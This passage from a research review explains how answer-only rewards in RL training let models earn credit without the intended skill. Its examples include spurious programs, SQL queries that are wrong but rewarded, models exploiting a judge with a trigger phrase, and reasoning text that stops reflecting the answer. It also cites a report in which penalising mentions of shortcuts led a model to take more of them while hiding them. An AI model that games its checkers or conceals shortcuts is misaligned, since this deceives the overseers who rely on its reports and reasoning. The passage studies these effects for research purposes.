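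In this dataset, however, each statement comes with four images. Goldman and colleagues gave a reward only if the same program was right about all four, which cuts the chance of random success from 1/2 to $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. Of 1,600 random programs, about 800 would pass with one image and 100 with four. This assumes that a wrong program's answers are like independent coin tosses. A nearly right program, such as one that checks for "exactly two" when the statement means "at least two", will pass much more often.

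Goldman and colleagues tested how much the four-image reward mattered:

| Training | Single images right (%) | All four images right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their version of Randomer, from scratch | 53.2 | 7.1 |
| Full method, each image rewarded separately | 58.2 | 11.2 |
| Full method, reward only for all four | 85.7 | 67.4 |

Always answering "true" would get 55.3% of single images right. In the second row, the model gets 58.2% of single images right. If its answers were independent, it would get all four right $0.582^4$, or 11.5%, of the time. The actual figure is almost the same, so success on one image barely predicts success on the next, as expected from spurious programs. In the last row, independence would give 54%, well below the actual 67.4%. That model is right about some statements on every image and wrong about others, as happens when a parser interprets some statements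 correctly and misreads the rest.

The stricter reward also makes success rarer, so a model needs a better starting point. Goldman and colleagues replaced words such as "yellow" and "3" with the categories *colour* and *number*, wrote programs for 106 of the resulting patterns by hand, and generated about 6,000 training pairs from them. They trained a parser on these pairs, then continued training it with the reward. A memory of previously successful patterns guided the search. Without this memory, the parser scored 77.2% after training on rewards, no better than the 77.7% it scored after supervised training. The approach depends on a small, closed domain, where 25 links between words and program tokens cover most of what people say.

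### Comparing programs with one another

*Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) used related statements from the same dataset instead of more images. If two statements both contain "yellow object above a black object", the matching parts of their programs should be the same. The model got an extra reward when those parts agreed.

This assumes that the programming language expresses a phrase the same way wherever it occurs. In the existing language, "There is a tower" became a check on boxes in one statement and a check on objects in another. Gupta and colleagues redesigned the language, and this alone raised the share of development-set statements that the model judged correctly for all four images from 64.8% to 73.6%. The consistency reward added another 2.3 points. Most of the improvement came from changing the programs the model could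 write, much as making a network read each digit separately ruled out most of its shortcuts. The check on answers is still needed, because a model that misreads a phrase the same way every time gets the full consistency reward.

In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) took the candidate programs that gave the right answers for a single statement and ran each one on about 80 scenes from other, similarly worded statements. Without needing the right answers for these scenes, they compared each program's output with the majority output and discarded any program that agreed with the majority on fewer than 80% of the scenes. They assumed that correct programs agree with one another, while spurious ones go wrong in different ways.

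When Lee and colleagues checked 30 examples by hand, 99.5% of the discarded programs were spurious, but the filter had removed only 40% of all the spurious programs. A stricter threshold removed 82% but produced a worse parser, perhaps because it discarded too many correct programs early in training. The filter raised the share of test statements judged correctly for all four images from 74.0% to 75.2%, and accuracy on questions about Wikipedia tables from 44.5% to 44.8%. Giving more votes to programs with higher probability under the model lowered the image result to 72.5%, below the 74.0% without a filter, presumably because it reinforced programs that were already probable.

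The majority can also be wrong. For "There are 2 black blocks", it favoured "at least two", but Lee and colleagues consider "exactly two" correct. The program for "exactly two" agreed with the majority on only 62% of the scenes, while a program that checked whether any box contained an object agreed on all of them. Goldman and colleagues, however, list "exactly 2" among their parser's misreadings of "there are 2". Testing on more scenes can show that two programs differ, but someone still has to decide which one matches the meaning of the sentence.

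### Language models that write database queries

Large language models now do much of this work, often by translating questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. A pretrained model can already write SQL, so it doesn't have to find working programs by choosing tokens at random, but researchers still commonly reward it based on the result of its query. In *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025), for instance, a query gets a large reward if its result matches the correct one exactly, a smaller one if the result is partly right, and a little just for running without an error.

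In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often such rewards go to wrong queries. They trained the model Kimi-K2.6 for 300 steps and compared its rewarded queries with expert-written ones using VeriEQL, a program that looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. VeriEQL found such a database for 28.8–38.4% of the rewarded queries, and 32.8% on average. The rate did not fall as the model improved.

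In one case, the correct query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item. Any query that returns nothing also earns full reward when the correct result is empty, so Zhu and colleagues rewrote questions with empty results. The 32.8% figure is approximate. VeriEQL misses some errors because it can't handle every query and sometimes runs out of time, but it may also treat two queries as different because of a database that would never occur in practice.

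More training of the same kind shouldn't be expected to reduce the rate. *Reward Blindness* (Shang, 2026) proves that if a type of error makes no difference to the reward, policy-gradient training has no systematic tendency to remove it. In the paper's simulations, errors that left the output unchanged persisted when the reward depended only on results. They disappeared when the reward also used error detectors, even unreliable ones.

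Zhu and colleagues therefore cut the reward from 1 to 0.8 when a query's result matched but VeriEQL had found a difference. They kept most of the reward because the checker can fail. The model had also ignored background information supplied with some questions. One question came with a note defining "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model counted recipes with less than 5. To address this, they subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the model didn't write out what each note required and check its query against those requirements. In a pilot test, ignored notes accounted for 8 of 33 failures before this change and 1 of 23 after it.

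Together, the two changes raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points on two versions of a benchmark, to 91.4% and 93.8%. People score about 93%. Correcting the training data made a bigger difference. Experts found errors in 52% of the original reference queries. Training on the uncorrected data lowered the model's accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points, while training on the corrected data raised it by 7.2 and 5.0 points, even without the new rewards. VeriEQL also needs a reference query to compare with. Guu and colleagues had no reference programs, since learning from results was meant to avoid the need to write them.

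*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares reward with likelihood. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, likelihood gives the question $1/p$ times as much weight as expected reward does, and GRPO gives it about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times as much. At $p = 0.01$, these factors are 100 and about 10. The paper's method approaches the likelihood weighting by averaging over only the successful attempts at each question. On mathematics problems, models trained this way matched or outperformed those trained with GRPO, and they solved more problems when given repeated attempts.

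Within a question, however, successful attempts still count in proportion to how often the model produces them, so a common spurious solution still outweighs a rare correct one. The extra weight on hard questions might make accidental successes more influential. Suppose 1% of attempts at any question succeed by accident. Accidents then make up about one in 80 successes on a question the model solves properly in 80% of attempts, but half of the successes on a question it solves properly in only 1%.

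## What language and vision models learn from answer-only rewards

About a third of the rewarded queries in Zhu and colleagues' database experiment were wrong, because the scorer mainly checked their results. Developers use the same kind of reward to train language models on mathematics and code, and vision-language models on questions about images. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, and often its format, but nothing else the model did.

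A model therefore earns reward for looking at an image or writing out a calculation only if doing so improves its final answer. Experiments from 2026 show that models can raise their scores substantially without learning to do either.

### Training without the images

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on geometry problems with diagrams. They ran 100 steps of GRPO under four conditions, which differed only in what came with each question. The gains in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

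| Training condition | Tested with the diagrams | Tested without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Text derived from the diagram | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| No diagram | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Plain grey canvas | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Before training, the model scored 17.5% with the diagrams and 6.8% without them. Training on grey canvases produced 52% of the gain from training on real diagrams. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 78% (95% confidence interval 64% to 92%).

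When Ye and colleagues counted only the 497 questions to which the untrained model already gave a readable answer, training on grey canvases still produced 51% of the gain. Learning to write answers that the checker can read may therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. Perhaps a model without a diagram can still practise choosing a theorem and doing the algebra, which helps when it later has a diagram to take the numbers from.

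The last column shows that all four trained models needed the diagrams at test time. The usual test for a blind policy, removing the input from a finished model, would correctly indicate that these models use their images. But it wouldn't reveal that training without images could produce at least half of the improvement. A researcher can only find that out by training a second model without the images and comparing the two.

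### Two images and one question

Ye and colleagues also wanted to know which visual skills had improved, so they made pairs of images that share a question but have different answers. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. In the first image, that point is K8, at (−1, −1). The second image moves K8 to (6, −1) and changes nothing else, so the answers are −1 and 6.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. If $C_{j,a}$ and $C_{j,b}$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, its score on $N$ pairs is

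$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}.$$

Only the image changes within a pair, so a blind policy receives the same information both times. If it always gives its most probable answer, it gives the same answer twice and can be right at most once. One of the two factors is therefore zero for every pair, which makes the total score zero. In this example, always answering −1 would get half the images right but no pairs. A policy that picked −1 or 6 at random for each image would get both right a quarter of the time, so a blind policy is guaranteed a score of zero only if it doesn't guess afresh each time.

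Both images are ordinary, unlike a blank canvas, so the model can't learn to treat the test as a special case. A wrong procedure can still pass if it happens to give the right answer for both images.

On this test, geometry training improved the model's ability to read the value of a marked point but barely changed its ability to find a named one. When an arrow marked the point, accuracy rose by 14.3 points after training with real diagrams and by 13.8 after training with grey canvases. When the question only named the point, accuracy rose by 1.8 points with real diagrams and fell by 2.8 with grey canvases. Ye and colleagues had decided in advance to treat changes within five points as equivalent to none, and the 1.8-point gain met that standard. The larger model improved slightly at finding named points after training with real diagrams, gaining 3.5 points.

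Longer training made the smaller model worse at finding and reading named points. Ye and colleagues trained it for 400 steps in two runs, using real diagrams throughout, and this time also let training change the part of the network that processes images. Accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but the share of pairs on which the model found the named point and read it correctly fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

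The cause of the loss is unclear. The three shorter runs with grey canvases also lost pairs that the untrained model had solved, and they lost largely the same ones. All three were wrong about the same 40 images and gave identical wrong answers on 39 of them. Runs with real diagrams often gave those answers too. The errors therefore can't come from the training images, but may come from the questions or from tendencies of the original model.

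### Questions that require looking

A policy that ignores the image earns too much reward on the geometry problems for training to discourage it. Ye and colleagues therefore built a training set on which such a policy would earn almost no reward. They generated 720 plots, each in two versions, with 8 or 12 labelled points. For every image, they asked which point satisfies a relation, such as being the lowest, and separately asked for a coordinate of that point without naming it.

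Without images, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model was right 0.3% of the time. At that rate, no more than about 1.5% of groups of five answers would contain a correct one, so GRPO would have almost nothing to reinforce except the answer format, which earned half the reward. With images, the model was right on some attempts and wrong on others, as GRPO requires, and also had a higher success rate than without them, for 93% of the prompts.

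Ye and colleagues then trained the model with ordinary GRPO. The reward scored each answer separately, with no bonus for getting both versions of a plot right. They tested it on new plots with 20 points, more than it had met in training. These are the accuracies in percent:

| What the question gives | Before training | After 30 steps | After 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only a relation, such as "lowest" | 42.5 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
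| The point's name | 62.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| The point's name and an arrow | 61.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 |

The model had never trained on the last two kinds of question. When Ye and colleagues replaced the test images with grey canvases, accuracy on questions that gave only a relation fell to zero. When they trained the model on grey canvases for 30 steps and tested it with real plots, its accuracy on those questions essentially did not improve in any of four runs.

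The most informative control kept the images but added a shortcut to each training prompt, a caption from which the model could read the answer. The model earned as much reward as before, but its accuracy on the relation questions rose by only 12.0 points in 30 steps, compared with 32.3 with the image alone. Since the reward and the images had not changed, the shortcut accounts for the difference.

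Training did not change the image-processing part of the network in these runs, so the language model received the same visual information before and after. It learned to find the relevant parts of that information. It also kept improving after the reward had stopped indicating any progress. The average training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on plots with 12 and 20 points rose until about step 75.

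Training only on such plots for 30 steps lowered accuracy on a collection of ordinary image questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When only a third of the training questions came from the plots, accuracy on the ordinary questions was 51.9%, and the gain on relation questions was 27.5 points instead of 33.0. Training entirely on ordinary questions raised accuracy on them further, to 54.8%. Each of these mixtures had only one run.

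The main limitation is that these findings concern coordinate plots. The trained model improved from 76.8% to 94.8% of pairs on an earlier set of plots by Ye and colleagues, but changed by at most 5.3 points on tasks with other visual formats, such as tables. A computer can generate plots in which a single movement changes the answer. Doing the same with photographs is much harder, and nobody has shown that the method works on them.

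### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

Models trained by RLVR usually write out reasoning before they answer, but a reward for the final answer doesn't require this text to describe how the model reached that answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the text matters by cutting it short. Suppose a model has written $T$ tokens of reasoning and then an answer. The researchers keep only the first $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ it gives to its original answer. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full reasoning, and average over all the places where the text could be cut:

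$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities, and it is zero when they are equal. If the model assigns its answer a 90% probability before writing anything and that never changes, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 10% until the last line and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

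Because CIR is an average over the length of the text, it also depends on when the reasoning takes effect. If the probability jumps from 10% to 90% after the first tenth of the text and the model spends the rest checking, CIR is only about 0.04, even though the reasoning determined the answer. A low CIR is therefore not enough to show that the reasoning had little effect, and needs support from another kind of test.

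Yu and colleagues added a second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning. They remove the final answer from the text and ask another language model to follow the reasoning, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. They call this test lenient because reasoning that skips steps can still pass.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained by GRPO on 40 kinds of generated puzzles and exercises, with 20,000 examples of each. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix-transformation task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. In one run on a number puzzle called futoshiki, a different model's reasoning shrank to the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

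To check whether the reasoning text was unnecessary, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly. This comparison gives much better evidence than CIR alone. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason scored 5.3 points lower on average than the one trained to answer directly, but on the other tasks it scored 18 points higher.

Reward reinforces reasoning, like opening a file, only if it leads to better answers. CIR and sufficiency both rose reliably on the tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. RLVR can therefore make reasoning matter more, but mostly on tasks where the model can't do well without it.

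An answer is no worse when the model solves the puzzle without relying on its written reasoning, but this harms anyone who reads that reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

### Making the reasoning matter

On eight of the tasks with reasoning scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. After RLVR, CIR was about 0.05 without these examples, between 0.18 and 0.28 with two or eight, and about 0.4 with 64 or 512. Sufficiency rose from below 0.1 to about 0.75 with 512 examples.

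Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. Reasoning was useful on these tasks, but the model hadn't been able to do it well enough. A few examples made its reasoning good enough for reward to reinforce.

The other repair needs no examples. Yu and colleagues added one of their two measures to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad R = R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}$$

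SR is the sufficiency score. Setting either weight to 1 generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same as with ordinary RLVR. The added reward contains no information about how to solve the task, so it did not reliably raise accuracy when the model's accuracy started near zero.

A model could earn the sufficiency reward by repeating the question in its reasoning. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question before scoring. The stricter score still rose, so most of the improvement seems to have been real. A model might also earn a reward for CIR without reasoning any better, by learning to stay uncertain until late in the text.

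### Wrong programs that pass the tests

In all these experiments the checker was right about the answers, but checkers sometimes make mistakes. For code, RLVR usually rewards a program if it passes a set of tests, and a few tests can't catch every error.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such mistakes affect training. MBPP, a popular set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 of these problems, using either the original or the extended tests as the reward. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests and registered the main analysis in advance.

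In the recorded runs, 2,821 programs earned reward by passing the original tests but failed the extra ones. The extra tests contain errors too. Some reject correct code, use inputs the problem rules out, or require a convention the problem never stated. Zhang reviewed every case under written rules and classed 1,342 of the programs, or 47.6%, as truly wrong. The interval for that share is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many cases come from the same few problems. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

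Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weaker tests than with the stronger ones. On 292 new problems scored with extra tests, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The weaker tests made progress look better than it was but hardly harmed the model.

Zhang's explanation is that the tests accepted mistakes the model was already making. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and measured how often programs that passed the weak tests failed the strong ones. This rate predicted which problems would produce false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. False rewards made up 45.9% of all rewards on problems with a known gap in their tests and 2.1% on the rest. The share of false rewards didn't grow over the 400 training steps.

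Training did have opportunities to reinforce bad programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the stronger tests, so the comparison favoured such programs. Where good and bad programs both passed, they got equal reward, so GRPO favoured neither over the other, as Shang's result would predict.

The wrong programs also did not converge on a trick. On the problem that produced the most persistent false rewards, all 55 wrong programs were different. Zhang also ran the two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth, but for one of them the test had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were short, so a stronger model might behave differently on longer problems.

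### Errors a model can learn to cause

Some studies of faulty checkers report far worse results, including complete collapse. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur.

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, at random. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$, so the advantage of being correct shrinks from 1 to

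$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With error rates of 15% and 5%, $J$ is 0.8. Learning is slower, but the updates still improve the model on average. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the formula doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

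A model can learn to exploit a checker's errors if a particular word triggers them, but not if they are random. In an arithmetic experiment, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker and 0.6% with one that accepted any response containing "python". When the checker was a language model that gave credit for phrases that usually introduce reasoning, 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

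This result probably differs from Zhang's because a magic word works on every question, whereas an incorrect program that passes the tests for one MBPP problem is useless on the next. Every update therefore reinforces the magic word. Guu and colleagues relied on the same effect to learn correct programs, but here it strengthens the spurious solution.

### Correct answers reached badly

A checker can also correctly accept an answer that the model reached through wrong reasoning. In an example from *ContextRL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model had to count the horses in a picture. It missed one horse and counted another behind a fence that wasn't there. As in the parity task, the two mistakes cancelled out, and the model correctly answered four. A better check of the final answer wouldn't catch these mistakes, because four is the right number.

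Lu and colleagues looked for correct answers with faulty reasoning while training an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on 29,000 questions. They flagged 20,600 of about 230,000 responses, or 8.9%. Human reviewers checked 1,000 of the flagged responses and found errors in 95.8%.

To address this, Lu and colleagues gave the judge, a larger language model, a full worked solution to compare with each response. The judge then rejected 82% of the faulty responses, against 50% when it had only the final answer. These figures make the method look better than it is, because the test cases were chosen from responses that the judge had already rejected when it had the worked solution. All the test cases were also faulty, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

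The effect on the trained model is better evidence. When Lu and colleagues removed only the worked solutions from their method, the average score on eight benchmarks fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the model on responses, up to 30% of which had faulty reasoning. This lowered one mathematics score from 63.1% to 61.3% but did not change a score for reading high-resolution images. Rewarding bad reasoning seems to do some damage, mostly on tasks that need several steps.

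### Scoring the steps

A more direct remedy is to reward each step. An answer-only reward gives every token in a response the same credit, including those in a sentence that describes a horse that isn't in the image. A process reward scores each step separately, usually with a process reward model, a second network trained to predict whether a step is good.

But the second network can make errors that the first learns to exploit. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes two common ways to turn step scores into a reward for the whole response: taking the lowest score or multiplying all the scores. Multiplying favors shorter solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a ten-step solution gets 0.60 and a two-step solution gets 0.90, so the model can raise its reward by writing out fewer steps.

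Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness fairly well on one set of mathematics problems but much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions scored low. When they trained a model directly on the combined scores, the scores rose but the number of correct answers didn't. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% under such a reward. In another case they cite, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers reworded the responses, which suggests that the scorer had been rewarding style.

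VeriGate, the method Agrawal and colleagues propose, applies plain GRPO with the ordinary answer check when a group of responses contains both right and wrong answers. It uses step scores only when every answer in the group is wrong, because the model would learn nothing from plain GRPO in that case. Such groups are common. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 45.6% of the prompts in one mathematics dataset gave no reward before training, and 39.9% still gave none after one pass through the data.

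In those groups, each step gets credit for its own score and for those of the steps that follow. If $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in response $i$, and the response has $S_i$ steps, then

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)},$$

where $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. A trick that raised every $c_{i,j}$ by the same amount would change nothing, because the mean would rise too. Agrawal and colleagues prove this, and count it as protection against gaming. The protection is partial, since a trick that appears in only some of the responses still puts those ahead of the others. The sum may also favour length. Ten mediocre steps that score 0.5 each give the first step a total of 5.0, while four good ones that score 0.9 give 3.6.

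Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. It makes learning possible on problems too hard for answer-only rewards, but does little directly to discourage invented evidence. A group with both right and wrong answers never reaches the step scorer, so a right answer in that group still gets full credit even if its evidence is invented.

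Formal proof offers a stricter kind of process reward. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on puzzles where they decide whether a statement is true, false or undetermined, given some facts and rules. The model writes one argument that the statement is true, another that it is false, and a third that the facts don't settle it. For the first two, it also writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A response with the right answer and an invalid proof still gets credit for the answer, but the part with the invalid proof loses its own reward.

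On three models, average accuracy was 1.8%, 6.4% and 5.0% higher than with the best competing methods. Some of this gain may come from a further stage in which the trained model repairs its proofs using Lean's error messages. Also, if the translation from ordinary language changes the meaning of a rule, Lean can accept a proof whose conclusion is wrong. There is no proof to check for the third argument, which is that the facts are not enough to decide either way.

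Even a correct proof doesn't show that the model needed it to reach its answer. A model might decide on its answer first and then write a valid proof, which would earn every process reward here and still have a CIR of zero. The correctness of the steps and the answer's dependence on them are separate properties, and rewarding one doesn't ensure the other.

### Penalising what the model admits

When a model takes a shortcut, the shortcut sometimes appears in its written reasoning, for example as a remark that a test checks only one case. A trainer could penalise such remarks to try to discourage the shortcut.

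Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives evidence that this can backfire. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training had acted directly on the written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

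These figures imply that the model took roughly 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, if the signs are a fair guide to the number. It mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it took without mentioning rose from about 11 to 46. Mentions fell by much less than 61%, probably because that figure counts words, and the model may have gone from discussing a shortcut at length to mentioning it once.

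In a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning shortcuts in the other run, though the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison. The increase in shortcuts may have another cause, since answer-only rewards can encourage them without any penalty on the reasoning text.

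The rewards that Yu and colleagues added carry a milder form of the same danger, because any reward on the reasoning trains the text along with whatever the text is supposed to reveal. CIR is safer than a penalty on particular words because it tests whether the answer changes when the text is cut. But a model that took a shortcut and never mentioned it could still score well if it left the answer until the end.

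## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is a paper whose title has become a common summary of how the two kinds of training differ. According to this view, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written answers teaches a model those answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) teaches it the task.

The evidence covers three outcomes that are easy to confuse. After a model has trained on a card puzzle, for example, a researcher can test whether it still solves the puzzle when the rules change, whether it has kept the abilities it had before training, or whether its answers depend on the cards and rules in its input. Most studies have measured only the first two.

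### Playing cards and street corners

Chu and colleagues used two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the first, the model has to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the test prompt includes the new values. For the cards 4, 4, 6 and K, 4 + 4 + 6 + 10 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires something like 4 × (13 − 6) − 4.

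The second task is to follow written directions through city streets. The model gives its turns as compass directions in training and as "left" or "slightly right" in the test. Chu and colleagues also changed the visual input in both tasks. They trained on black cards and tested on red ones, and they trained on New York streets and tested on routes in cities around the world.

They first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised training. They then continued with either more SFT on expert answers or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation. These are the results on the changed tasks, in percent:

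| Change in the test | Task | Before the split | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New card values | Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values | Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Left and right | Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Left and right | Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards | Cards, images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | Navigation, images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

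SFT lowered every score and reinforcement learning raised every score, though the gains varied widely. With new card values, the model still failed about 85% of the puzzles after reinforcement learning. The largest gain, in the last row, comes from a benchmark of only 18 routes, where the percentages match 3 completed routes before training, 2 after SFT and 14 after reinforcement learning. The two rows for "left" and "right" show scores for single steps. With images, the model completed no more than 1% of whole routes under that change after either method.

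Reinforcement learning also needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the original model, every run failed. The model wrote long, unstructured answers (in one case a Python program to search for a solution), so it received no useful reward. Too much SFT was also harmful. One model had trained so long on compass directions that it got fewer than 1% of steps right with "left" and "right", and reinforcement learning didn't fix this. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the model with the best score after SFT isn't necessarily the best starting point for reinforcement learning, and cites evidence that earlier checkpoints can be better.

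The two methods also gave the model different practice. In reinforcement learning, the model could try a card puzzle up to five times and received a message after each failure, while the SFT data contained only single, correct answers. The test counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, reinforcement learning raised accuracy with the new card values by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points for ten attempts. When they tried SFT on transcripts that included errors and feedback, accuracy with the new values still fell. They concluded that SFT itself causes the memorisation, but those transcripts still used only one rule for the face cards.

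Chu and colleagues collected some evidence on whether the model uses its input. In the image version of the card task, reinforcement learning made the model better at naming the four cards, while SFT made it worse. They attribute the improvement to a reward based on outcomes, but their reward also subtracted 1.5 whenever the model misread the cards. Rewarding only the answer might not have improved card recognition, since the geometry models that Ye and colleagues trained made at least half their gains without seeing the diagrams.

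### A rule that never changes

The face-card rule was the same in every training prompt, so a model could ignore it without losing likelihood or reward. Reward therefore can't have taught the model to read the rule. The model could already do this to some extent, since it got 80.8% of steps right with "left" and "right" before the two methods diverged. More SFT seems to have destroyed that ability, while reinforcement learning left it intact. If so, the test on changed rules partly measured whether the model had kept it.

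Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card task and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". Test prompts renamed them, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Early in SFT, the models usually answered with the new names, but they soon stopped.

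Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" version, in which the prompt told the model to use the new names but the scorer accepted only the old ones. A model can succeed there only by ignoring the instruction. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, in percent:

| Training | Usual names | New names (three sets) | Fake version | Larger grid, two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 93 | 19 |
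| SFT on answers, names varied | 91 | 84–92 | 0 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 100 | 22–80 | 3 | 28 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers, names varied | 100 | 97–100 | 0 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55–76 | 0 | 10 |

The model in the first row could still play Sokoban, but it no longer used the move names given in the prompt. Varying the names in training fixed this without any reward. Each example used four random words for the moves, so a model that ignored the prompt couldn't reliably produce the right word.

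The same reasoning applies to the cards. Suppose every puzzle contains a king, which counts as 10 in half the prompts and 13 in the other half. A model that ignores the rule will use the right value at most half the time. This halves its best possible reward and adds at least ln 2 (about 0.69) to its average loss, so both objectives favour reading the rule.

Training on varied names did not help with harder puzzles, but training on written reasoning did. Reasoning also accounts for much of the difference between SFT on answers and reinforcement learning. Without varied names, SFT on reasoning averaged 58% on the three sets of new names, compared with 67% for reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues compared SFT on short expert answers with a method that let the model practise, so the content of those answers may partly explain their result.

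These results don't show that SFT can do without reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task by reinforcement learning, then took the reasoning from its correct responses. Their reinforcement learning baseline was also weak for the second model, Llama-3.1-8B, which reached only 43% on Sokoban with the usual names. On card puzzles with five cards instead of four, that model did better with reinforcement learning (37%) than with the best kind of SFT (23%).

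### Longer training and better data

Two replies from 2026 examined a different kind of generalisation, in which models are trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects, with no change of rules. Earlier studies of this setting had also usually favoured reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently beat SFT on legal translation, and cites similar results for classifying documents and answering medical questions.

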